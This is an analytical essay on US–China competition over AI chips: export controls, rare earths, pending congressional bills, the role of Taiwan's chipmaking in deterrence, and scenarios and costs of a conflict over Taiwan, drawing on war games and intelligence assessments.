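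The same arithmetic shows what it would take to match an American cluster. Consider 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each performing 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

- **H200:** 2,500 ÷ 989 is about 2.5, so a developer would need about 253,000 of them.
- **Huawei 910C:** 2,500 ÷ 780 is about 3.2, so a developer would need about 320,000, more than half of Huawei's reported plan for 2026.

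Comparing chips by raw operations can overstate or understate Blackwell's advantage. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a model generates text, and by that measure only about 167,000 H200s would match the Blackwell cluster. But Blackwell chips, unlike the H200, can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which can double their advantage on work that tolerates the lower precision. Blackwell systems also join 72 chips so tightly that they work almost as one, while H200 servers usually join eight. Jobs that need more chips spend more time exchanging data and have more chip failures.

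The count also leaves out software and electricity. Engineers have spent years tuning AI programs for Nvidia's chips, and moving them to Huawei's takes work. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's large system used more than twice as much power per operation as Nvidia's, which matters less in China, where electricity is plentiful. Nvidia has also started shipping Blackwell's successor.

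### Rare earths and the truce

China's strongest counter-measure is control over rare earths, which go into the magnets in motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply, although the ores are not especially rare. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, Beijing began to require export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Some foreign carmakers soon had to stop production for lack of parts.

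The two governments then escalated in quick succession. On 29 September 2025 Washington issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business in which they owned at least half. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025) calls this a significant expansion. Ten days later Beijing added more metals to its export controls and claimed the right to license foreign goods that contained even traces of Chinese rare earths. The claim closely resembled the American rule on goods that depend on American technology, and Chinese officials had learned how to use such controls from being subject to them.

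Each government could now seriously damage the other within weeks, and neither could protect itself quickly, because a rare-earth refinery or a chip industry takes years to build. This mutual vulnerability led to the Busan truce, which suspended the autumn's new measures on both sides (Blank Rome, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, 2025). China kept its April 2025 licensing system and the United States kept its chip controls, so each could still hurt the other.

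Mutual dependence has pushed the two governments towards restraint, but both are spending heavily to escape it, China by trying to make enough good chips and the United States by trying to refine enough rare earths. Whichever government succeeds first will have less reason to hold back.

### Time and leverage, or self-reliance and distrust

Supporters of the controls argue that compute is China's tightest constraint. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser whom Khawam quotes, calls the shortage of advanced chips "the central bottleneck" keeping China from overtaking the United States. Some Chinese engineers agree. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist gave China at most a 20% chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years, and mainly blamed the lack of compute. If AI is starting to speed up AI research, a delay now could matter more than a similar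 delay did in 2022.

On this view, selling even second-rate chips is a mistake. McGuire argues that no policy can be permissive, enforceable and safe for American security at once, and would ban all AI chip exports to China. Supporters also think the controls give the United States bargaining power, because Chinese negotiators repeatedly asked for better chips during the Biden years.

The opposing case has had strong advocates inside the Trump administration. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that strict controls give the Chinese market to Huawei and its domestic rival Cambricon, and that Chinese AI should instead depend on American chips that Washington can cut off. Huang told the Senate that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Anthropic's chief executive, who likened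 the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", also runs a company with a stake in the debate, since it would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors.

Before 2022 Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips. The controls gave Huawei customers who could not go elsewhere, and whose money and complaints help it improve. So the controls have very probably sped up Chinese self-reliance, though nobody can say by how much. But Beijing had been subsidising its chip industry for years before the controls began, and when Washington allowed H20 sales again, Chinese officials told companies not to buy the chip. Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association said in January 2026 that imports would not weaken China's determination to innovate independently, and that their purpose was "to catch up better". This seriously weakens Sacks's argument, because Washington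 gains little lasting leverage over buyers who plan to leave as soon as they can.

Switching between blocking and allowing H20 sales to China may have been worse than consistently doing either. The United States showed Chinese companies that it could suddenly cut off their supply, then offered them the chips anyway.

The controls also make it harder for Chinese leaders to believe that Washington wants only safety or stability. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the latest proposals in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Yet the damage to diplomacy has so far been limited. The rule on overseas data centres took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the meeting still went ahead warmly. But the AI talks they have agreed to require little trust. A treaty limiting AI development would require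 far more, and Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether the United States was using it to lock in its lead.

### The bills before Congress

Congress may soon turn much of this policy into law. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, called a significant endorsement. Faisal describes three measures:

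- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- **The Chip Security Act** would require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allies 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

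The 30-day review may have less effect than it seems. It copies the procedure for arms sales, under which members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block a sale. Khawam notes that none has succeeded, because the president can veto them. The ban on Blackwell-class chips would matter more. It would reassure those who fear another sudden reversal, but Trump could no longer offer those chips to Xi in exchange for concessions.

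## How Taiwan's chip factories affect the chance of war

Taiwan, which China claims, makes nearly all the chips that Congress wants to keep from China. This could make war less likely, because the United States and China would both lose a great deal if the factories stopped, but it could also give one or both of them a reason to fight.

### From a design to a server

Engineers design an AI chip with specialised software, most of it American. TSMC then builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. For each layer, a machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating called photoresist, and gases or liquids etch the pattern into the material below. The finest layers require ASML's extreme ultraviolet light machines. After dozens of layers and about three months, TSMC has a wafer full of dies, the small rectangles that become processors.

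A data centre can't use a bare die. Advanced packaging joins several dies to one another and to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. TSMC often mounts them on an interposer, a chip-sized network that lets the dies exchange data (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). The Council on Foreign Relations lists the packaging firms Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware and the server makers Wistron, Wiwynn and Inventec among AMD's Taiwanese suppliers. Server assembly is the easiest of these steps to move, and Taiwanese companies already do some of it in Mexico and the United States.

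In August 2025 Taiwan produced virtually all of the most advanced AI chips, according to *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025). Its share of the wafers has since fallen a little, because TSMC's Arizona factory produced its first wafers of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that October. But those wafers still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, former White House official David Feith told a Taipei forum in June 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). So nearly every advanced AI chip still passes through Taiwan. The often-quoted figure that Taiwan has 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips describes 2019 and comes from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association.

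Replacing this capacity takes years even for TSMC. The company took about four and a half years to go from announcing its first Arizona factory, in May 2020, to volume production there in late 2024. At that pace, a factory announced in July 2026 would start production around the beginning of 2031. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that operating costs in Arizona are far higher than in Taiwan and that TSMC struggles to find engineers who can maintain the machines and oversee production. Taiwan's top graduates join TSMC, while many top American graduates prefer Silicon Valley or Washington. A region without a company like TSMC would need even longer. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) estimates that alternative sources of chips will take decades to build, and warns that Europe is short of money and political will.

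### Would both sides have too much to lose?

The journalist Craig Addison called Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield", meaning that it protects the island because a war would do too much harm to both the United States and China. *Beyond the Silicon Shield* (2026) emphasises that the United States and its partners have a strong reason to defend the Taiwanese factories they rely on. The idea also holds that Beijing hesitates to attack because Chinese industry needs the chips too. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Taiwan could strengthen the shield by becoming indispensable to AI in other ways, since allies would then be more likely to defend it.

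Research on trade and war gives this some support. Doubling the trade between two countries cuts the probability of armed conflict between them by roughly 30%, according to a paper by Ling Feng and three co-authors, summarised in CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*. A 2% chance of conflict in a given year would fall to 1.4%. But this is an average over many pairs of countries, and few of them resemble China and Taiwan, because China's government denies that Taiwan is a country.

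Trade in strategic goods may also affect the chance of war differently from other trade. *Microchips and sneakers* finds that the peaceful effect of trade can fade as the weaker state gets better at exploiting its gains from trade. The American chip controls stem from a similar worry.

The United States sent warships during crises over Taiwan in the 1950s and in 1996, before TSMC dominated advanced chipmaking, and China did not invade then either. So Taiwan's chip factories cannot be the only thing that has kept the peace. Defense Priorities, an American think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, considers them weak protection and argues that chips do not justify an explicit promise to defend Taiwan.

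China still buys many ordinary Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and household appliances. A war would cut off this supply and disrupt much of China's other trade. The loss of chips could deter China's leaders if they were undecided about going to war, but it would be only one of many losses.

### Why captured factories would stop

China might instead invade to take the factories. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) points out that conquerors have often fought for resources, citing Japan's seizure of Indonesian oil fields in the Second World War. An oil well keeps producing under a new owner who can operate the pumps.

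An advanced chip factory in Taiwan would not keep running for long after a war began. TSMC's best production lines depend on ASML for spare parts and servicing, on Japanese companies for photoresist and other chemicals, and on American firms for software and other machines. These supplies would probably stop as soon as the war began. Photoresist deteriorates in storage, so a stockpile would last months at most. Each wafer has to go through every step, so a production line would halt if nobody could repair just one type of machine.

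Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invader would find the factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the most advanced machines remotely. Many engineers might also flee or refuse to work. Defense Priorities concludes that the captured industry would have little real value.

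China could still question engineers, study the machines and take finished chips from warehouses, which might save its own industry years of trial and error. Older production lines would be easier to restart, though China already has many of its own.

Some American analysts want to make sure China could not use the factories. A 2021 paper in the US Army War College's quarterly proposed that the United States and Taiwan plan to destroy them in a war. A Council on Foreign Relations article calls such threats unnecessary and counterproductive. The threats add little if the factories would stop running anyway, and Taiwanese voters might not trust a partner that planned to destroy their most important company's factories.

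### The chokepoints behind TSMC

Pham and Scholten base a theory of deterrence on this dependence. They argue that if TSMC could make its best chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs, its factories would be a reason to invade, because China could seize them and quickly gain the most advanced chipmaking technology. The deterrent is therefore the whole chain of foreign suppliers that TSMC relies on and nobody can replace. They call it a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers locked their shields together.

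On this view, what countries trade matters more than how much they trade. A country that exports $10 billion of ordinary steel is more exposed than one that exports $1 billion of irreplaceable optics for chipmaking machines. This would explain why Russia's large energy exports did not stop it from invading Ukraine. Russia could sell its oil and gas elsewhere, but a country that loses access to ASML cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines from anyone else.

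The research behind the theory, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (*Review of International Political Economy*, 2026), examines whether all international crises escalated, comparing trade in complex supply chains with ordinary trade. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers record which conditions were present in each case and look for combinations that regularly accompany an outcome. The article concludes that complex supply chains promote peace on the whole and that bringing production home can unintentionally make peace less secure.

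This kind of result shows which combinations of conditions go with peace or escalation, but it gives no effect size comparable to the 30% in the trade study, so it can't show how much one more chokepoint would reduce the chance of war. Studying crises also leaves out countries that trade so profitably with each other that no crisis begins. Many countries that share complex supply chains have other reasons not to fight, such as alliances, and the effects of these are hard to separate from the effect of trade. The article includes a case study of chips in relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington, but the outcome of that case is not yet known.

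The theory is most convincing as an argument that seizing the factories would not benefit China. That removes one motive for an invasion, but it does not deter leaders who want Taiwan for political reasons. The supply chain can deter them only if China depends on it before a war and would suffer from losing access. Pham and Scholten think China still depends on it, because its chip industry needs foreign machines and American design software. They think the threat of losing these could even discourage a blockade, if other governments made clear in advance what would trigger a cut-off and what would end it.

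### What China has left to lose

The export controls weaken this deterrent. If Chinese companies can't buy the best Taiwanese chips in peacetime, they have less to lose in a war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick add that an attack could then help China catch up by cutting American companies off from those chips as well. That incentive would remain even if the factories stopped running once China captured them.

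To see how the incentive changes, suppose American companies obtain 10 units of new compute a year, nine of them from chips made in Taiwan. The figures are invented, and each pair gives the American amount first.

| China's position | New compute in peacetime | After Taiwan's factories stop |
|---|---|---|
| Buys freely: 5 units from Taiwan and 1 made at home | 10 and 6 | 1 and 1 |
| Cut off: 2 units, all made at home | 10 and 2 | 1 and 2 |

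If China can buy chips freely, it loses five-sixths of its new compute when Taiwan's factories stop. If it is already cut off from those chips, it loses no new compute, and its supply goes from a fifth of the American supply to twice the American supply as the latter falls.

China is somewhere between the two rows, because Chinese companies still buy some Nvidia chips and rent others abroad, and TSMC makes nearly all of them. The second row also depends on Chinese factories continuing to run, but they use Dutch, Japanese and American machines, and a war would probably end the remaining servicing and deliveries. Existing data centres would keep running after Taiwan's factories stopped. American companies own far more of the chips already installed, so their lead would shrink over several years.

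Supporters of the controls can also reply that selling China more chips would strengthen its armed forces, which could make an invasion easier to win as well as more expensive. Pham and Scholten accept that denying China these chips buys time. But they oppose broad controls because they expect that benefit to be outweighed by the incentive the controls give China to become self-sufficient. They prefer narrow restrictions with clear conditions for lifting them.

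They also concede that the choice depends on when war is most likely. If the danger is mostly in the next few years, a technological edge now may be worth more than Chinese dependence later. They assume the danger will last much longer, and cite assessments that China will not have its own working extreme ultraviolet machine before 2030.

Neither argument shows that chips would decide whether there is a war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that politics will remain the main factor in Beijing's decisions about Taiwan. Cutting off America's supply of chips would give China's leaders a strong reason to go to war only if they believed that the United States was close to an AI breakthrough that China could not match, and China's published plans show little sign of that belief.

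### Why AI matters more to Washington's view of Taiwan

Sherry Hsiao argued in a September 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations that AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. The Communist Party claimed the island decades before large language models existed, and Xi has tied his legacy to bringing it under the party's rule. For the United States, each new generation of AI systems has made Taiwan's factories more valuable.

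As evidence, Hsiao cites the proposal to stop Chinese companies from having their AI chips made at foreign foundries. A government that wanted Taiwan for its factories would have little reason to do without them. The proposal is good evidence against the idea that China wants to capture the industry, but weaker evidence that AI has made no difference to Beijing, because China would lose less by disabling TSMC if it no longer needed the company.

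Hsiao wants Washington to use its dependence on Taiwan's chips to make a business case for stability, both at home and with Beijing. In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (2026), Lyle Goldstein warns that the same dependence is dangerous, because the need to protect TSMC's factories could draw the United States into a war with China, a nuclear power that cares far more about the island. Officials in Taipei have been telling American foreign policy experts that Taiwan is indispensable. Goldstein thinks TSMC's investment in Arizona may come to look like "a large bribe" for American protection.

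A Brookings paper makes a wider case for staying out of a war over Taiwan. It argues that a larger American defence budget might not solve the problem, because China could increase its own spending and the resulting arms race could raise the risk of war.

Goldstein is right that chips are a poor reason to enter a war that has already begun, because fighting over the factories would probably halt production even if the United States won. The economic case is for preventing a war, which the two governments could do through military deterrence, reassurance about Taiwan's status, or both. But an American threat to intervene deters an attack only if Beijing believes it, and Chinese planners can see that intervention would not save the chip supply. Unless Washington has other reasons to fight, the factories therefore protect Taiwan least when Beijing is seriously considering an attack.

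### What Arizona changes

The United States could also reduce its dependence by making more of the chips itself. TSMC has repeatedly increased its planned investment there:

| Date | Total pledged | What the plan added |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $12 billion | The first factory |
| April 2024 | More than $65 billion | A plan for three factories in all |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | Three factories, two packaging plants and a research centre |
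| July 2026 | $265 billion | About four factories for chips at 2 nanometres and below |
| December 2026 | $365 billion, in the White House's count | No detailed plan yet |

Reports disagree on how much TSMC has committed to invest in the United States. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced another $100 billion at a ceremony with Trump in Phoenix on 4 December, according to Stimson's *Chip giant TSMC announces surprise $100B US investment* (2026). The next day the White House put the total at $365 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Trump breaks ground on TSMC chipmaking expansion in Arizona* (2026). But Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026) reported that the company had confirmed a total of $265 billion. The totals probably differ because TSMC's formal statements still listed the older figure after Wei's announcement and the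 company had published no schedule for spending more, as EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) reported.

The pledges are a poor guide to output. TSMC expects to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on capital projects worldwide in 2026. At that rate, the pledged $365 billion would use its entire capital budget for nearly six years, leaving nothing for Taiwan. According to TechSpot, TSMC gave no construction timeline when it made the July pledge and said the pace would depend on demand.

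In early December 2026 only one of TSMC's Arizona factories was in volume production. It makes 4-nanometre chips, which are less advanced than those from TSMC's best factories in Taiwan. Deutscher reported that Apple expected the number of its chips from the plant to pass 100 million by the end of the year, and that AMD had shipped millions of processors from there. Apple's chips go into consumer devices, not AI data centres. The second factory should start making 3-nanometre chips in volume in 2027.

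Trump has said he expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. Hsiao doubts that chip factories in Arizona can make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage, partly because of labour and water shortages. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought real independence from Taiwan's chips was unlikely before 2030. American packaging plants would also have to be ready. Feith also wants more production of circuit boards and older chips, so that China cannot restrict their supply as it did with rare earths.

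Many people in Taiwan worry that the move will make their island expendable. Pham and Scholten expect the United States to be less willing to defend Taiwan if it can get enough chips elsewhere. Critics also accuse Washington of "hollowing out" the industry. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, rejected that claim at the Taipei forum, saying that Taiwan's chip industry was developing better than ever. After the July pledge, Taiwan's government repeated its policy of keeping the largest capacity and the most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMCが米国に追加投資 政府「最大の生産能力や最先端技術は台湾に」* (2026).

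Goldstein fears the opposite, that TSMC's Arizona factories will bind the United States more closely to Taiwan. This is plausible while those factories depend on TSMC's packaging plants and research in Taiwan, since a war would leave them with wafers that nobody could finish. Only a nearly complete American supply chain would make Taiwan expendable on economic grounds. Pham and Scholten therefore accept a TSMC factory in Arizona but oppose any attempt to rebuild the whole chain in the United States.

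The move would also eventually reduce what China could gain from an attack, because once factories elsewhere could meet American demand, stopping Taiwan's would slow American AI much less. In this respect, the Arizona factories should make Taiwan safer. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick warn that as that point approaches, Beijing could have a reason to act sooner, while an attack would still set back American AI.

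The United States is unlikely to become independent enough of Taiwan this decade for either effect to be complete. But political beliefs about that dependence could change faster than chip production can move. Feith had to deny rumours that the United States would no longer need Taiwan within 18 months. A president who believed them might treat the island as expendable years before factories in Arizona could replace Taiwan's.

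## How a war over Taiwan could start and what it would cost

China could attack Taiwan without invading it. Its options, from mildest to most severe, are harassment by ships and aircraft, cargo inspections, a naval blockade, missile strikes and a landing by troops. The milder options carry less risk and would bring smaller losses, but they work only if Taiwan's government gives in. If it refuses, China could take the island only by invading.

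### Pressure short of force

China already uses the mildest option. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) reports that Taiwan's defence ministry counted 294 flights by Chinese military aircraft near the island in November 2026. Nearly half crossed the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the Taiwan Strait. Chinese coast guard ships entered restricted waters around Kinmen, Taiwanese-held islands close to the mainland, four times. They also ran two law-enforcement patrols east of Taiwan, as though China already policed those waters.

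*Weishe on the Water* (Carraway, 2026) treats naval exercises, deployments and displays of new weapons as parts of one Chinese strategy of coercion. Western theorists usually separate deterring an opponent from forcing it to act, but a single Chinese patrol can do both.

Taiwan sends its own pilots and crews to meet the Chinese ones, which tires the Taiwanese and wears out their equipment. The United States can sell Taiwan arms or sail warships through the strait. These responses don't end the pressure, but they don't have to lead to a fight. The main danger is an accident. When a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in 2001, the Chinese pilot died and China held the American crew for 11 days before diplomats settled the matter. A collision with a Taiwanese aircraft would be harder to settle, because Beijing cut off official contact with Taipei in 2016.

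China could also seize a small outlying island. In a war game organised by Taiwanese groups, China took Pratas, a remote island in the South China Sea, and the Taiwan team responded by condemning China at a press conference. Domino Theory's *Taiwan’s East Coast No Longer a Strategic Barrier* reports that a retired admiral helping to run the game made the team redo its move. The game ended the next day in a battle on the main island. The game is poor evidence on whether restraint would have kept the peace, because the admiral had ruled out the mild response.

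### A coast guard quarantine

In a quarantine, China would order ships bound for Taiwan to stop at a Chinese port for inspection, and its coast guard would board some of those that refused. Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, explained at CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025) that international law treats a blockade, but not a quarantine, as an act of war. Because Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, it could describe even quite warlike measures as police work.

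The coast guard would not need to stop many ships. In the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) scenario, commercial traffic ceases after China seizes a few, because shipping companies won't take the risk. In its "Justice Mission 2025" drill last December, China practised blockading Taiwan's main ports and intercepting its energy imports. It sent 14 coast guard vessels, which suggests that the coast guard would have an important role, according to ISW's *China Taiwan Special Report, December 31, 2025* (2025).

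Taiwan could accept the inspections, escort ships past them or fire on the boarding parties. The United States could insure merchant ships or escort them. At the CSIS event, Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities doubted that many countries would join in, since a detour for their ships would hardly threaten their survival.

A quarantine becomes hard to contain once someone opens fire. If Taiwan's navy damaged a Chinese coast guard ship, Chinese leaders would be under pressure to send warships to protect the others. But if Taiwan held its fire and accepted the inspections, it would concede that Beijing decides what enters Taiwan's ports.

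### A naval blockade

In a blockade, China would use warships, submarines, mines and aircraft to stop merchant ships from reaching Taiwan. *Lights Out?* (Cancian, 2025) describes 26 CSIS war games about a blockade in 2028. China could use four levels of force, from boarding ships to attacking Taiwan itself, American forces and possibly Japan. The other side also had four levels, from Taiwan defending only the waters near its coast to the United States striking the Chinese mainland.

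The organisers fixed the level of force on each side in 21 games and let the players escalate or back down in the other five. After each week of play, models calculated how many ships had got through and how much electricity Taiwan could generate.

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| Chinese coast guard and militia boats against Taiwan alone | Taiwan's military could defeat the effort |
| Chinese submarines and mines against Taiwan alone, with American munitions | China destroyed 40% of inbound ships |
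| Open attacks at sea against American and Taiwanese convoys, one example | Electricity fell to 35% of normal, then recovered; over 100 merchant ships lost |
| Players free to choose their level of force | Two of five games became a general war |

In the convoy example, each side also lost dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft. In the free games, most teams were reluctant to escalate, but they answered each apparent escalation with a small one of their own. In two games, these exchanges ended with American missiles hitting the Chinese mainland and Chinese missiles hitting Guam and Japan.

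Two of the five games led to a general war, but that doesn't establish a 40% chance of one, because five games are very few and the players knew that nobody would die. The organisers also assumed that Taiwan would resist, and they excluded nuclear weapons. The games are better evidence about supplies, which depend more on ships and fuel tanks than on the players' willingness to take risks.

### How long the fuel would last

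Taiwan imports more than 97% of its energy. It generates about 43% of its electricity from natural gas and 35% from coal, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Early this year it had enough gas in store for 10 or 11 days and enough coal for about seven weeks. If no ship got through, nobody saved power and other sources kept running, the supply would shrink in two steps:

| Time since the last delivery | What has run out | Share of normal electricity left |
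|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 10 | Nothing | 100% |
| Day 11 to about day 49 | Gas | 57% |
| After about day 49 | Gas and coal | 22% |

The CSIS model gives a similar result. Electricity would be down to 20% in the ninth week, enough only for emergency services, but food would last much longer.

Gas is hard to stockpile because it must be kept extremely cold to stay liquid. The legal minimum reserve rises to 14 days' supply in 2027, but that would delay the first drop by only a few days. Rationing could do far more. A Taiwanese model in Domino Theory's *How Long Taiwan Can Keep Its Lights On* combines the 2027 gas reserve and 40 days of coal with a year of renewable power. Together they would produce about 90 terawatt-hours, a third of what Taiwan uses in a year. If the government cut demand by 70%, that would last about a year. But Taiwan would have to meet its renewable energy targets first,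 and a cut that deep would close most of its factories.

Taiwan's limited gas supply would also put the United States under time pressure. The CSIS researchers suggest that Washington could delay direct military action for a week or two while it built a coalition. Taiwan's gas would be gone or nearly gone by then. Taiwan could gain time for diplomacy by storing more fuel and arranging now for ships that would run a blockade, particularly gas tankers. Convoys would also depend on Japan, where cargo would move onto American and Taiwanese ships for the last stretch.

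The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025) published a memo on "Energy Siege", another game about this weakness. Five teams played out ways China could squeeze Taiwan's energy supply short of war. The organisers worried about cyberattacks as well as ships, because Taiwan's fuel imports and power stations are concentrated in a few places.

### Missile strikes

China could also cut off Taiwan's gas by destroying the only three terminals where tankers unload. The Irish Times' *Taiwan prepares for war, but China has other options* (2026) discusses a "blockade by fire", which could starve the island of supplies while disrupting other countries less. China would not have to stop and search foreign ships, and ships bound elsewhere could sail on.

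Taiwan could shoot down some of the missiles and repair some of the damage. Russia has bombed Ukraine's power grid for years without forcing a surrender, but Ukraine has friendly neighbours that can send supplies over land. The United States could provide more interceptors, though it has used many in its war with Iran.

Interceptors and repairs would not stop the launches. American or Taiwanese forces could stop them only by attacking launchers on the mainland, which would mean bombing a nuclear power. Beijing could not be sure the attackers would spare its nuclear missiles. China's strikes would also kill Taiwanese civilians, making it much harder for a government in Taipei that might have negotiated over inspections to do so.

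### Invasion

An invasion would probably begin with missile strikes and cyberattacks on air bases, ships and command posts. Troops would then cross at least 130 kilometres of sea in landing ships and civilian ferries. Taiwan would attack the fleet with mines, drones and truck-launched missiles, and American submarines and bombers could also attack it from a distance.

Chinese commanders would have to decide whether to hit American bases in Japan and Guam first. Doing so would bring the United States into the war, and probably Japan too, but if they held back, American aircraft from those bases might sink the invasion fleet. In CSIS's 2023 war games, China usually struck the bases, and the opening attacks also sank two American aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships, the Taipei Times (2023) reported.

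CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops. When Taiwan fought alone, China won. In a smaller Japanese game the same year, with about 30 players, the invasion failed after two weeks and China lost 156 warships, according to the Taipei Times (2023).

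Both studies are nearly four years old, and China has built many ships since. But The Straits Times' *Taiwan says 'unpredictable' China strengthens air and sea control nearby* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Taiwan's defence ministry, which has reason to stress the threat, still judged that China lacked the capability for an amphibious assault.

Most war games end when the fighting does, so they leave out what a defeat would do to China. Foreign Policy's *A Failed Chinese Invasion of Taiwan Would Be Disastrous for Xi Jinping* (2026) presents the conclusions of a German Marshall Fund study of this question. CSIS also warned that failure might destabilise the Communist Party's rule. Fear of that outcome is a good reason not to invade, but if an invasion began to fail, the same fear would give Xi a reason to escalate rather than withdraw.

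### What a war would cost the world

Bloomberg Economics published the best-known estimates in January 2024. They show the fall in each economy's output in the first year:

| Economy | War that draws in the United States | Year-long blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | 10% | 5% |
| Taiwan | 40% | 12% |
| China | 17% | 9% |
| United States | 7% | 3% |

A 10% fall in world output would be about $10 trillion. By comparison, output fell by about 3% in 2020, the worst year of the Covid pandemic. The war estimate assumes that the world loses Taiwan's chips, China's trade with its main partners shuts down and investors panic. In 2022 the consultancy Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, excluding sanctions and knock-on effects.

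Both estimates are probably too low now, because much more of the world economy depends on AI chips. Nvidia's quarterly revenue has grown more than sixfold since late 2023. But governments that saw the losses coming might keep more trade going than Bloomberg's economists assumed. American intelligence agencies expect heavy losses for the world economy even if the United States stays out of the war.

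### Is China planning to attack?

US intelligence agencies concluded in a joint assessment in March 2026 that China's leaders had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed timetable for unification (Office of the Director of National Intelligence [ODNI], 2026). They expected Beijing to keep preparing for eventual unification "short of conflict" during 2026, and said Chinese officials knew that an invasion could easily fail.

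This seemed to conflict with earlier warnings about 2027, the centenary of China's military, the People's Liberation Army. Xi has told the military to be able to win a war over Taiwan by then. In December 2025 the Pentagon repeated that China was on course to be ready to win if ordered, according to Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025). Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) adds that the Pentagon thought China was refining options to take the island by "brute force".

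Both assessments can be right, because an order to be ready by a certain date is different from a decision to attack on that date. After 2027 Xi may have a military option he lacks today, which he could use in 2028, in 2035 or never. Swift thinks the date has had too much attention, and had been just as worried about an attack in the years before it.

The March assessment has two weaknesses. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) pointed out that it came while Trump was taking a softer line on China and preparing to visit Beijing, and that the agencies gave little of their reasoning. The more serious weakness, raised by analysts at the Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, is that the public assessment covers only an invasion. Chinese officials might well consider a quarantine "short of conflict", so the assessment gives little reassurance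 about a quarantine, the route that needs the least preparation.

Expert surveys suggest that routes to war short of an invasion deserve more attention. In a CSIS survey of 87 American and Taiwanese specialists, published in January 2024, about nine in ten of the Americans thought China could carry out a quarantine of Taiwan, about eight in ten a blockade, and only about a quarter an invasion. The Taiwanese specialists were more sceptical about all three.

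In 2025 results from an Atlantic Council survey of 357 strategists, 65% expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years. That figure is the share who expected an attack, not their estimate of its probability, since someone who thinks an attack barely more likely than not would also say yes. A 50% chance over ten years is about 7% a year if the risk is constant. So a strategist could expect an attack within a decade and still agree with the intelligence agencies that 2027 will probably pass without one. None of these surveys is a tested forecast, and nuclear powers have never fought a war over Taiwan, so there is no past rate to use as a guide.

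### Purges and the war with Iran

Xi has removed many of the commanders who would run a war. In October 2026 the party's Central Committee ratified the expulsion of 16 senior officers, including Zhang Youxia, formerly the military's highest-ranking general. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M’Ba and Ho, 2026) concludes that the military has lost a lot of operational experience just before its 2027 goal, and predicts more dismissals.

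The purges probably make an invasion less likely in the next year or two, because new commanders would have to coordinate the army, navy, air force and missile units under fire. Erickson (2026) points out in *Latest Pentagon Report* that the purges have not stopped the military from acquiring weapons and skills for a war over Taiwan. The purges may also make Xi's judgement worse, because officers who have watched their superiors disappear are less likely to tell him that a plan would fail. Taiwan's defence ministry thinks the purges have made Chinese decisions less predictable.

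The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, has given Chinese planners more to study. Taiwan's ministry lists how quickly American forces used up ammunition, the strain on air defences, the difficulty of expanding production and friction with allies. All four would matter more in a war with China, which has far more missiles than Iran and much larger factories. These problems could encourage China to attack while American stocks are low.

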